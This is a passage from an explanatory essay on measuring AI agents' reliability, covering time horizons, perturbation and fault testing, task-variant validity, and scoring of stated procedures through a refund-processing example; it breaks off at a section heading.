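An agent's 80% horizon can be much shorter than its 50% horizon. When METR first tested GPT-5 in 2025, the model had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, about five and a half times its 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). For o3, the horizons were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.6. If GPT-5's curve held all the way to 99%, its horizon there would be about half a minute. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because a few faulty tasks would be enough to keep any agent below 99%, but it does show that a 50% horizon is of little use to a shop that can't tolerate mistakes.

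An 80% horizon is still an average over tasks of similar length, so it doesn't measure consistency. The steady agent and the erratic agent could have the same 80% horizon.

The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* infers that the ratio between them is roughly constant, so the gap isn't closing, although individual models can depart from the trend. It lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. As of October 2026, it had no METR horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and no 80% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR sometimes skips a release because its capacity is limited.

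METR was also running out of sufficiently hard tasks, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the expanded set as "nearly saturated". The shortage should affect the 50% horizon first, because the 80% horizon lies among shorter tasks, of which METR has more. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones. Models did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

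The shape of the curve adds some uncertainty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AIs, while difficulty rises fairly steadily elsewhere. If so, an 80% horizon in that range is hard to estimate precisely, because a slight improvement in a model could move it from a few minutes to half an hour. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is near the top of that range.

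Human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplied all the human times by the same factor would shift the 50% and 80% horizons equally, so the ratio between them is probably more reliable than either one alone.

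The 80% horizon may also be much shorter in real jobs than in tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He attributes the difference to tests that favour tidy tasks whose results a program can check. However, he doesn't compare OpenAI's results with new METR measurements, and the tasks that OpenAI's staff give to agents may have changed over those months. Even so, a company choosing an agent would do better to measure success on a sample of its own work than to estimate it from METR's curve.

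## Changing the conditions of the task

Suppose an agent passes the same refund task a hundred times, but only because it always refunds the first order listed on the customer's account, which in this test is always the right one. Its pass^k and outcome consistency are perfect, but it will refund the wrong order when a real customer complains about a different one. As with Susie and her cigarettes, repeating the same test won't reveal the mistake, but shuffling the orders probably will.

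Evaluators can make several kinds of change to a task, and the agent shouldn't respond to all of them in the same way.

| Change | Refund example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant details | The customer makes typos, the field `purchase_date` becomes `order_date`, or the orders appear in a different sequence | The same refund |
| Faults | The payment tool times out, or its reply arrives cut in half | The same refund, paid once |
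| Facts that alter the right procedure | The purchase falls outside the returns window, or the customer fails the identity check | Refuse, ask a question or hand the case over |

Testing how an agent handles faults is difficult. When a payment tool times out, for example, the payment may already have gone through, and an agent that tries again may pay the customer twice. The agent should check whether the payment went through before retrying, and the grader has to count the payments to catch duplicates.

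The evaluator also needs changes that alter the right procedure, to catch an agent that refunds everybody. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) describes pairing each task the agent can complete with a blocked version, in which the agent shouldn't carry out the request as stated. A blocked version can be infeasible because it lacks something the task needs, such as the refund tool. It can also be ambiguous because it leaves out a requirement or includes two that conflict. For example, the customer might want a refund for "the jacket" after buying two.

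In a trap, the obstacle appears only after the agent starts work. For example, a refund request might look fine until the agent opens the payment record and finds that the bank has already returned the money. The agent should then stop, although it was right to start. The evaluator should also keep the original task in the test, because otherwise an agent that refuses everything would pass.

### ReliabilityBench

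Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, combines repeated runs with rewording and faults. The benchmark has three settings:

- **k** is the number of runs at each task, all of which must succeed.
- **ε** (epsilon) is the perturbation level. At 0, the agent gets the original instruction. At 0.1, the instruction has synonyms, different date formats and reordered requirements. At 0.2, it also has paraphrases, irrelevant details and a user who corrects themselves partway through.
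- **λ** (lambda) is the fault level. At 0, the tools work normally. At 0.2, about 17.5% of tool calls go wrong, through timeouts, limits on how often the agent may call a tool, incomplete replies, changed data formats or out-of-date data.

Together they define a "reliability surface":

R(k, ε, λ) = the average of pass^k over all tasks, at perturbation level ε and fault level λ

For example, R(2, 0.2, 0.2) is the average probability that two runs both succeed when the agent faces both the heavier rewording and the faults. The values of ε label sets of changes, so 0.2 isn't necessarily twice as hard as 0.1.

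One of the tasks is to book Bob the cheapest flight from London to Paris on a certain day. The database has one flight priced at 500 and another, AA-500, priced at 300. The agent passes if Bob ends up with a confirmed booking on AA-500. A rewritten instruction is a correct variant if the same end state should satisfy it, as with "Find Bob the least expensive flight". The agent can search in a different order or write a different reply and still pass. Gupta adapts this idea from metamorphic testing, in which software testers check whether a program's results for related inputs compare as they should.

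End-state equivalence is only as reliable as the check on the end state. The check on Bob's booking, as the paper describes it, would also pass an agent that booked him on both flights. Another listed change replaces a date with "tomorrow", which is equivalent only if the agent can find out today's date.

Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran in two scaffolds: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion, which also has the model review its failures. There were 480 runs for each model, covering three levels of ε and two of λ, with two runs per condition. Another 320 runs tested types of fault separately.

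Gemini's success rate fell from 96.88% with the original wording to 88.12% with rewording at ε = 0.2, and GPT-4o's fell from 95% to 88.75%. These rates combine runs with and without faults. Gemini's successes fell from 155 to 141 out of 160 runs. Each task supplies eight of those runs, so two tasks that became impossible when reworded could account for the whole drop.

The results on faults are weaker still. Agents passed 93.75% of runs when the only faults were limits on tool use and 98.75% when the only faults were timeouts, a difference of four runs out of 80. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, which suggests but doesn't establish that ReAct, the simpler scaffold, handles faults better.

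Some of the published figures don't fit the design. In the chart of the surface, pass^2 is 96.88% with no changes and 84.0% with rewording and faults together. Both figures should be multiples of 2.5%, because 20 tasks in two scaffolds give 40 pairs of runs at each point. Gupta also claims that single-run scores overstate reliability by 20–40%, although the largest drop in the results is about 13 points.

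ReliabilityBench is more useful for its design than for its results, because it used only two runs per condition, tested only two older models, and left its heaviest level of rewording untested. However, the larger Princeton study also found that rewording a task can make agents perform considerably worse.

### Two agents with the same baseline

The scores in this table are invented, to show how a change of conditions can separate two agents.

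| Condition | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Original refund tasks | 90% | 90% |
| Reworded | 88% | 76% |
| With tool faults | 86% | 70% |
| Reworded, with tool faults | 84% | 45% |
| Purchase outside the returns window | 85% | 20% |

Agents A and B look equally good on the original tasks. If rewording and faults lowered B's pass rate independently, B would pass 90% × (76/90) × (70/90), or about 59%, of the tasks that have both. It passes only 45%, so each problem makes the other worse, which separate tests of rewording and faults would not have shown. Perhaps B loses track of an oddly worded request while it is retrying a tool. For A, the same calculation gives 84%, which matches its actual pass rate.

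The last row suggests a different problem, because B usually pays refunds that it should refuse. It may be recognising refund requests and paying them without applying the policy.

### Checking that a variant is the same task

B's lower scores on the reworded tasks count against it only if those tasks are fair. Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as the Same Task?*, propose four checks that the evaluator can make before any agent attempts a variant:

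1. The variant is well formed, with no required field missing.
2. The evaluator's rules allow this kind of change.
3. The facts, relationships and outcome that define the task are the same as before.
4. At least one approved method still completes it.

Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice to company A. If someone adds a note to the invoice telling the agent to pay company B, the task is the same, because A is still owed the money. Changing the payee on record from A to B is a smaller edit, but it creates a different task. Disabling the usual payment route changes the plan and not the task, provided that another approved route still works. (Removing routes is also a way to find out whether an agent has a fallback method.)

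A common shortcut for checking a variant is to replay a saved solution on it and see whether the solution still works. Shahriyar and colleagues tried this on 96 small cases. The saved solution failed on 32 valid variants because the edit had disabled or renamed its usual route, although a backup route remained. It succeeded on 16 invalid variants where the edit had changed what counted as finishing the task.

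Another shortcut is to accept a variant if its text is similar enough to the original. Software can measure this with embeddings, which turn texts into numbers so that similar texts lie near each other. With four embedding models, this method accepted 75–100% of edits that changed the task, such as replacing the payee. It also rejected 24–45% of valid variants containing a hostile note, because adding a note changes an invoice's embedding more than replacing the payee does.

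Evaluators often ask a model to write the variants, and some will be invalid. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026), 8 of 144 sampled machine-written tasks were invalid, mostly because they were ambiguous, left out information or needed a function that the software didn't have. If a similar share of Gupta's reworded tasks were invalid, the invalid ones could account for more than half of Gemini's drop.

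Having a person attempt the task is slower but more convincing. For the robotics benchmark *RoboWits* (2026), people tried 60 of the generated tasks by operating a simulated robot by remote control. They completed all 60 but judged the generated solution feasible for only 55, so an evaluator who relied on those solutions would have discarded five achievable tasks.

A change to the starting state can also break the grader. An extra record added as a distraction might satisfy the success condition before the agent acts. To prevent this, *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) checks that the requirements start out unmet in all 3,678 of its variants.

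Some tasks are difficult to vary because the grader stores only one answer. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) had a model propose variants of tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. All 332 feasible tasks allowed a different starting state, but only 93 allowed different details in the request. For many of the others, the grader compared the result with a fixed reference file that the researchers couldn't regenerate. An evaluator who wants to vary a refund test should therefore have the grader calculate the correct amount from the order instead of storing it.

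A variant can also make the same task harder. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) adds ambiguous or changing requests and confusing records to customer-service tasks without changing the correct sequence of tool calls. An agent that fails may know the procedure but have trouble working out what the customer wants. Whether that should count against it depends on how often real customers behave this way.

### Longer tasks

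A shop might test an agent on single refunds, then give it a backlog of two hundred. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) studied how success changes as tasks get longer. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, sorted into four groups by how long each task would take a person. They planned for each model to attempt every task three times in each of two scaffolds, and 23,392 of the 23,760 runs finished.

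The paper's main measure is the reliability decay curve, which plots pass^k against task length. A flat curve means the agent is as reliable on long tasks as on short ones. But the paper's curves and main tables report the success rate of single runs, so they show how accuracy declines with task length, not how consistency does. The paper also gives partial credit for completed subtasks, weighted by importance. In one software task, finding the cause of a slow database query is worth 0.25 and writing the fix is worth 0.35.

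The table shows averages over the ten models in the ReAct scaffold.

| Measure | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full success, all tasks | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Partial credit, software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Partial credit, web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Partial credit, documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The decline is steep for software tasks and almost absent for document tasks. One reason may be that the time a person needs for a task is a poor guide to how much work an agent must do. Some document tasks that take a person 45–60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while comparable software tasks need 15 to 25.

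Two of the models behaved much like the invented agents above. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B each passed about 75% of the shortest tasks, but on the longest tasks Qwen passed 34.3% and Llama 54.5%. Testing them only on short tasks would have given no reason to prefer Llama.

Khanal and colleagues also claim that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent. They treat a task of 30–120 minutes as about four short tasks in a row, so a model that passes a share p of short tasks should pass p^4 of the longer ones. This predicts 33% for Qwen3 30B, which passed only 22.2%. But eight of the ten models did better than this calculation predicts, so the results don't support the claim in general.

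The study can't fully separate the effects of length and difficulty, because its long tasks aren't extended versions of its short ones. Every run also had the same limits of 70 steps and 120,000 input tokens, which long tasks are more likely to reach. A shop could isolate length better by giving the agent queues of 5, 50 and 200 similar refunds in random order, and checking whether accuracy falls towards the end of the queue.

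Missing runs can make an agent's success rate look too high. In a trial for the same study, three models on free accounts ran out of daily quota after the short tasks but before the long ones, which raised their apparent success rates by up to 15%. The researchers then switched to paid accounts. Evaluators should report how many planned runs finished at each task length.

### Unfamiliar situations

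An agent may also face a situation where none of its existing methods works and it must find a new one. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests this with AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds. Some resemble simple video games, while others simulate things like plant growth. The agent first explores a world for as long as it chooses, without a goal or a score, and can reset it at any time.

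The agent then faces one of three tests. It may have to choose the correct picture of a hidden part of the grid, reach a target arrangement without using the reset, or report when one of the world's rules changes. There are 129 problems in all.

The researchers recruited 517 people and collected about 20 attempts at each problem. They took the 80th-percentile score on each problem as the human result, which averaged 90.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.9%, the best of the models they tested, and o3 scored 27.5%. Opus's highest score was for reaching targets (55.8%), and its lowest was for spotting rule changes (19.8%).

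The models often kept applying the rules they had learned while exploring, even after noting evidence against them. They also explored differently from people. Resets made up about an eighth of people's distinct actions, and people often repeated nearly the same steps after a reset, as if to see what one small change would do. The models rarely did this. Warrier and colleagues suggest this difference explains part of the gap between the models and people, but they haven't tested whether more resets would help a model.

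The comparison favours people, since each model had only one attempt at each problem and saw the grid as text. The prompt also affected scores, with Claude 4 Sonnet's average on a subset of 24 problems ranging from 0.06 to 0.26. Models released since Opus 4.6 may do better. But these factors seem unlikely to explain all of the 50-point gap.

A shop can adapt the rule-change test from grid worlds to an agent that handles refunds. Partway through a series of requests, the evaluator could shorten the returns window on the policy page from thirty days to fourteen and check whether the agent's next decisions follow the new limit.

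### When a narrow skill is enough

A shop that takes refund requests only through its own web form doesn't need an agent that can master unfamiliar games, and may not even need one that understands slang. Testing for these abilities costs money and could lead the shop to reject a cheaper agent that would have done the job.

In the invented scores, the gap between A and B can depend heavily on how the conditions are weighted. A simple average of the first four rows gives A 87% and B 70%. But if 70% of the shop's requests resemble the original tasks, 20% have unusual wording, 8% run into tool faults and 2% have both problems, weighting by those shares gives A 89% and B 85%. If B is much cheaper, that four-point gap may be acceptable.

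B's job is narrow, but that doesn't excuse its result in the returns-window row, because refusing requests outside the window is part of the job. If one request in ten falls outside the window and B pays 80% of those, it wrongly refunds 8 of every 100 customers.

Accepting a narrow skill is easiest to justify where the shop controls the conditions. It can keep its form and field names fixed, but it can't prevent outages at its payment company. It also needs to notice when a condition changes. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and evidence that applies to them. When the model, prompt, tools or workflow changes, someone has to retest the affected parts.

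### Choosing variants from the intended use

For the refund agent, the evaluator could choose variants as follows:

1. Collect the conditions the agent will meet from past tickets, tool error logs and planned changes to the shop's software or policy.
2. Write down the correct response to each condition before running the agent.
3. Include every common condition, and rare ones where a mistake would be expensive.
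4. Change one thing at a time, then test combinations that occur together. During an outage, for instance, customers may send the same request twice.
5. Hide some variants from the people who adjust the agent, so that they can't tune it to the test.
6. Weight the results by how often each condition occurs, and report costly failures separately.

Rare faults would hardly ever appear in a test at their natural rate. Pan and colleagues compare adding errors deliberately to accelerated testing, in which engineers put a product under extra stress so that it fails sooner. The shop could make 20% of tool calls time out during the test, even if only 1% do in practice, and then adjust the result to the real rate. If the agent fails to recover from one timeout in five and a refund takes five calls, timeouts will spoil about 5 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 1%, of real refunds. This assumes that timeouts occur at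 random, but in a real outage every call may fail for an hour, so the test should include an outage as well.

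## Asking for the procedure and scoring what the agent states

An agent might process a hundred refunds correctly without encountering an expired card. The evaluator could write another test for that case, but asking the agent what it would do is quicker. Its answer is a stated procedure, meaning the steps an agent gives when asked how to do a task, or how it did or will do a particular one.

An agent that describes a procedure correctly may still be unable to carry it out. But its description can reveal gaps and false beliefs that wouldn't show up in a series of successful runs.

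### What to ask, and when

The evaluator can ask the agent for a general method ("How do you process a refund in this shop?"), a plan for a particular case before it acts ("This customer's card has expired. How will you refund her?"), or an account of what it did ("How did you refund this customer?").

Evaluators can use an agent's general method as evidence of what it has learned or read about the task, and its plan for a specific case as evidence that it can fit a method to the facts. For example, an agent may correctly answer that refunds go back to the original card, but then plan to refund that card even when it has expired.

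An agent's account after a task is evidence of what method it thinks it used. If Susie annoyed Joe by tapping but thinks her smoking annoyed him, she would say that she smoked when asked how she did it, and anyone who had noticed the tapping would spot her mistake. But the account is weak evidence that the agent had a method before it started, because the agent can usually reread its own trajectory and describe what is there.

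The rest of the prompt can also contain the procedure being tested. *BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from about 27,000 laboratory protocols, which are written instructions for experiments. In its protocol-writing task, the prompt includes every step, and the model only has to organise and connect them. Likewise, an agent with the refund policy in its prompt may be copying the policy, so a test of what it knows unaided has to leave the policy out.

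The question shouldn't give away the answer. "Do you verify the customer's identity before paying?" strongly suggests that the answer is yes. The evaluator should instead ask the agent to list the steps in order, with one action per step and the conditions under which each applies. Answers vary between conversations, so the evaluator should ask in several and report how often each essential step appears.

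Asking for a plan may change how well the agent does the task. Writing down the steps could help it notice that it needs the order number, or it could commit the agent to an approach that turns out to be unavailable. In *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had four models reason about an experiment and outline it as a list of structured steps before writing the protocol in prose. This raised three models' scores for similarity to a reference text by about 3–4%. It didn't help the fourth, a small model with no special training on protocols.

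*SupChain-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of supply-chain work, presents a framework in which the agent writes its own executable procedure, and reports that agents used tools better and more consistently with it than with the alternatives. Both results suggest that planning helps, but Sun and colleagues measured the text and not its execution, and the supply-chain framework may have succeeded because of something else in its design.

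An evaluator can measure the effect of asking for a plan by doing so in a random half of the runs. If the two halves score differently, the more useful score is from the half that matches how the agent will work in practice. General questions belong in a separate conversation, so that answering them can't help the agent with the test.

### Writing the reference procedure

To score an answer, the evaluator needs a reference procedure to compare it with, and should write one before reading any answers. Someone who knows the job lists the steps. For each step they add the acceptable ways of doing it and its preconditions, which are the things that must be true before it starts. They also mark each step whose omission disqualifies the whole answer. For refunds, the result might look like this:

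| Step | Acceptable ways | Only after | Does omission disqualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the order | By order number or email address | | No |
| 2. Verify the customer's identity | Emailed code or security question | | Yes |
| 3. Check the purchase against the returns policy | | 1 | Yes |
| 4. Pay the correct amount once | To the card, or by bank transfer if the card has expired | 2, 3 | Yes |
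| 5. Send a confirmation | Email or chat | 4 | No |
| 6. Resolve the ticket | | 4 | No |

*LabCompiler* (2026) tests whether systems can repair faulty laboratory protocols. It treats a step as critical if a later step relies on the state it produces. Its example is the quenching step that should come before washing labelled cells.

That definition is a good start but needs adjusting for stated procedures. Checking the returns policy depends on finding the order, but an answer that leaves out "find the order" does little harm, because nobody can check the purchase date without finding the order. Leaving out the identity check matters more, because the payment tool may work just as well without it. A practical rule is to imagine someone following the text exactly. If the omission would prevent them from reaching the goal, or let them reach it in a way that causes serious harm, it should disqualify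 the answer.

The table can list alternatives within a step. When two methods have different steps, the evaluator should write a reference for each, score the answer against both and keep the higher score. Otherwise, an agent that describes one good method will lose marks for leaving out the steps of the other.

The reference should also leave the order of steps open where it doesn't matter. *SOPBench* (2025), a customer-service benchmark, turns each business's rules into a graph of functions. Unlike a numbered list, a graph can record that two checks must both come before payment without fixing which comes first. The table has a column for preconditions so that it can record this too.

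The reference will still miss some correct methods. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) takes its 149 tasks from changes that scientists made to published protocols during real experiments, so people evidently don't always use the published version. An expert should look at every stated step that matches nothing in the reference. If the step is correct, the evaluator adds it and rescores all the agents.

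### Recall, precision and critical steps

With the reference written, the scoring goes in this order:

1. Split the answer into single actions.
2. Match each action to at most one reference step, and accept the match only if the details are correct.
3. Check for the critical steps. If one is missing, the procedure fails.
4. Calculate how much of the reference the answer covers, and how much of the answer belongs there.
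5. Check the order.
6. Check whether the answer gives the right conditions of use.

Coverage has a standard measure, step recall, and so does relevance, step precision:

step recall = matched steps / steps in the reference

step precision = matched steps / steps in the answer

Suppose an agent gives five steps: find the order, check the returns policy, pay the refund to the card, offer a voucher, and send a confirmation. Four of these match steps in the six-step reference, so recall is 4/6, or 0.67, and precision is 4/5, or 0.80. Despite these scores, the procedure fails because it leaves out verifying the customer's identity, so anyone with an order number could collect the money.

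Another agent might include the identity check and the voucher but leave out the confirmation and the closing of the ticket. It would get the same recall and precision as the first agent, although a shop could follow its procedure without paying the wrong person. Because recall and precision do not reflect this difference, the check for critical steps comes first and overrides the rest.

Precision likewise gives every unmatched step the same weight, so the voucher lowers the score as much as an instruction to delete the customer's payment record would. The evaluator should therefore also list forbidden steps, any of which disqualifies the answer.

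High recall can easily accompany low precision. The first version of *SOP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of business procedures, includes an example, though it concerns what an agent did rather than what it stated. Each task in one procedure needed five of the 25 available tools. The agent eventually finished the tasks but called at least one wrong tool in every run.

Programs can do some of the matching quickly. Liu and colleagues compare steps by their embeddings and count a reference step as covered if its similarity to any stated step is at least 0.7. But "refund purchases up to 30 days old" and "refund purchases up to 60 days old" will probably have almost identical embeddings. The rule also lets one stated step cover several reference steps, so an agent can get too much credit for a vague sentence. Embeddings are better for proposing matches that a person or a model then confirms.

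Sun and colleagues break each step of a procedure into an action, its objects and its parameters, such as a temperature or a concentration. They align the actions first, then compare the objects. They compare the parameters only if at least half the objects overlap, because a correct temperature doesn't help if the sample is wrong.

Scoring a procedure by how many words it shares with the reference is a poor substitute for comparing the steps. Sun and colleagues trained one version of their model, Thoth, to match the reference's steps and another to match its text. The second scored slightly higher on BLEU, a common measure of word overlap (45.5 against 43.6), but much lower on step order (52.4 against 73.3).

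The number of steps is also a poor guide, because agents divide up the same work differently. When training Thoth, Sun and colleagues reduced part of the reward as an answer's step count moved further from the reference's. For a six-step reference, a five-step answer keeps 87% of that part, while a nine-step answer gets none of it. That may be sensible for training a model to write concisely, but an evaluator who scored refund procedures this way would halve this part of the score for an otherwise perfect answer that split "verify the customer" into sending a code, reading the reply and comparing the two.

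### Measuring order

Order is usually measured with Kendall's tau. The evaluator takes every pair of steps that appear in both the answer and the reference, and counts the pairs in the same order (C) and in the opposite order (D):

tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tau is 1 if all the pairs agree and −1 if the order is completely reversed. If an agent gives all six refund steps but lists resolving the ticket before sending the confirmation, one of the 15 pairs is in the wrong order, so tau is (14 − 1) / 15, or 0.87. An agent that lists paying the refund before checking the returns policy also gets 0.87, although following that order will mean paying people who have no right to a refund.

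Sun and colleagues also use a stricter rule. An answer gets credit for order only if its actions match the reference exactly, or if one list can be turned into the other by leaving out steps. On their benchmark, 24 models scored between 11 and 26 out of 100 under this rule, and between 53 and 76 on a more lenient measure based on the longest series of actions that the answer and reference share.

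This gap doesn't show that the models usually put steps in a dangerous order. Under the strict rule, the five-step refund answer above gets zero because it adds a voucher and omits two of the reference's steps. Without the voucher, it would get full marks for order, despite the missing identity check. The rule also gives zero to an answer that swaps steps whose order doesn't matter.

The "only after" column works better for scoring refund answers. For each step in the answer, the evaluator checks whether its required predecessors come earlier, and counts a missing predecessor as a violation. The five-step answer satisfies three of its four requirements, because it checks the policy after finding the order, pays after checking the policy, and confirms after paying. It violates the requirement to verify identity before paying, because it omits the identity check. Tau would still be a perfect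 1, because it compares the order of only the steps that the answer includes.

### Conditions of use

A procedure can be correct for most customers and wrong for some. The evaluator should list the situations that change what the agent ought to do, such as a late return, a failed identity check, an expired card or a payment the bank has already reversed. The score is the share of these situations for which the agent gives the right response.

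People explaining a job often leave out exceptions they know well, and agents may do the same. After the open question, the evaluator can ask, "What would make you stop or do something different?" The evaluator can then describe each exception the agent still hasn't mentioned and ask what it would do. It is useful to record which exceptions the agent raised without prompting, because an agent that handles an expired card only when someone mentions it knows what to do but may not think to check.

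### Scoring beliefs in methods that don't work

So far, an agent can do well by describing one good method, even if it also believes in several bad ones. The false-method condition, which comes from the newspaper-shop debate, rules this out. Yang writes it as a formula:

∃x Kφ(x) ∧ ∀x (Bφ(x) → φ(x))

Here φ(x) means that x is a way to reach the goal, K means that the agent knows this, and B means that the agent believes it. In words, the agent knows that at least one particular method works, and it is right about every method it believes works.

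To turn this into a test, the evaluator gives the agent a list of working and failing methods and asks whether each one works. The failing ones should be tempting, such as marking the ticket "refunded" and assuming that this sends the money. The evaluator should first try every method in the test shop to confirm whether it works. *LABBench2* (2026), a benchmark for biology research, similarly requires that each error its experts plant in a protocol would cause an unambiguous negative result.

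Suppose the list has four working methods and six failing ones, and three agents judge it:

| Agent | Working methods accepted | Failing methods accepted | Share of working methods accepted | Balanced score | Share of accepted methods that work | False-method condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 100% | 0 | 40% | Fails |
| Cautious | 3 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 75% | 0.75 | 100% | Passes |
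| One false belief | 4 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 100% | 0.83 | 80% | Fails |

If the evaluator gives marks only for accepting methods that work, an agent can get full marks by accepting every method. On open questions, an agent can similarly gain marks by listing every method it can think of. *LABBench2* discourages this in its error-finding task by telling the model to return only one important error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes.

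The balanced score is the share of working methods the agent accepts minus the share of failing methods it accepts. An agent that accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero, and one that guesses scores zero on average. However, the agent with one false belief scores higher than the cautious agent, which never accepts a method that fails. If that false belief could leave customers without their money, the shop should prefer the cautious agent.

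The share of accepted methods that work is closer to how people use the word "know", which Phillips and George found to be graded. An evaluator could set a threshold for this share when mistakes have minor consequences, and apply the strict condition when the consequences are serious.

The agent should be able to answer "I don't know", because having no view on a method, as Janna has none on the other shops, shouldn't count as accepting it. It should also be able to answer "it depends" and explain on what, because a method may work only in some situations.

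Short lists are easy to pass by luck. An agent that tossed a coin for each of the ten methods would accept at least one working method and no failing ones about 1.5% of the time. If the list had only two failing methods, it would do so 23% of the time. The evaluator shouldn't reveal how many methods work, and should present each one in a new conversation so that the agent can't reason by elimination. The evaluator should also ask the open question before presenting the list, because the list may suggest methods to the agent.

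Even a long list can miss some methods. If the agent names others when answering the open question, the evaluator can try those in the test shop too.

Choosing between right and wrong options also seems to be hard for agents in practice. In *SOP-Bench*, a revised version of the business benchmark, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a video-annotation procedure with either the six tools it needed or those six plus 20 distractors. The model completed 37% of the tasks with six tools and 20.8% with all 26. The experiment measured actions, so it doesn't show that the model would have endorsed the wrong tools if asked.

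### Who or what should grade the answer

An expert can recognise a correct method that the reference doesn't include, and can tell a harmless omission from a dangerous one. A rubric makes experts' marks easier to compare, but it can hide a fatal mistake if it only adds up points. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026), a system that plans biological experiments and carries them out with robots, has a 100-point rubric for generated protocols. It gives 30 points for keeping to the task, 30 for accurate content, 20 for experimental logic, and 10 each for structure and detail. A protocol with no sound logic could in principle score 80. An expert using such a rubric should check the critical steps separately.

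A model judge is cheaper and can examine an answer one step at a time. *BioPRM* (2026) has a model classify each step of a protocol as correct or in error, and then judge the whole protocol. One of its error types is a violated prerequisite, such as a step that relies on something that hasn't happened yet. Under its prompt, the model should mark a step as correct unless there is a sufficient basis for finding a substantive error. An evaluator of refund procedures may want the opposite default for critical steps, so that an unclear identity check fails until a person reviews it.

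The *BioPRM* prompt contains the research question and the protocol but no reference procedure, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge. If the judge and the agent are wrong about the same thing, the judge will miss the mistake. Giving the judge the reference procedure and the list of failing methods should help.

Figures for agreement between judges and experts are easier to find for completed runs than for stated procedures. Those from the tool-use audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues may not apply to stated procedures, because describing a refund is a different kind of output from carrying one out. The evaluator should have experts grade a sample of the answers and calculate Cohen's kappa between their grades and the judge's.

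A formal plan checker is a program that works through the steps without carrying them out. The evaluator specifies the starting state and each action's preconditions and effects. The checker takes the steps one by one, stops if a precondition doesn't hold, and otherwise updates the state. At the end, it checks whether the state meets the goal. For the five-step refund answer, it would stop at the payment because the customer's identity is still unverified.

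A plan checker doesn't need a list of approved methods, because it accepts any sequence of actions that satisfies the rules and reaches the goal. *LABBench2* uses a similar method for molecular cloning, in which scientists copy pieces of DNA. The model writes a complete protocol in a simple formal language, and programs check the individual components and then the whole protocol in simulation.

The checker's verdict depends on its rules. If they omit card expiry, it will approve a refund to an expired card. The checker also requires the agent to write in a formal language, so an agent may fail because of a misplaced bracket. The evaluator could have a model translate an ordinary answer instead, but the model might add an identity check that the agent left out. A checker is probably worth writing for a shop's refund rules because there are few of them, but it may not be for a task such as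 calming an angry customer.

The remaining option is to have someone else follow the text exactly. This can expose instructions that look complete but aren't. Nandi and colleagues describe a real patient-registration procedure with two separate steps for verifying the patient's insurance. Neither step explains how to do it, and it isn't clear why there are two. Experienced staff might know what to do, but someone following the text literally would get stuck.

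It is hard to find someone who will follow the text literally. A helpful person or a capable agent will fill the gaps without noticing, so the test will measure their know-how instead of that of the agent that wrote the procedure. Evaluators should tell them to stop and write down the problem whenever a step is unclear or impossible. A machine with few actions has less room to improvise. The robot in *BioMARS 2.0*, for example, has 13 action interfaces, which separate laboratory operations from details such as how its arm moves.

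The evaluator can test whether the person or agent following the procedure is repairing it by giving them faulty procedures. *LabCompiler* plants three kinds of fault that would work here: a wrong parameter or material, a missing critical step, and two distant steps that contradict each other. If they still verify the customer when the procedure omits that step, they are repairing the text. It also helps to have them attempt some refunds with no procedure. If they succeed just as often, their success with the agent's text is weak evidence that the text is good. These tests should be run in the test shop, since anyone who follows a faulty procedure exactly will pay the wrong people.

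### What the published benchmarks measure

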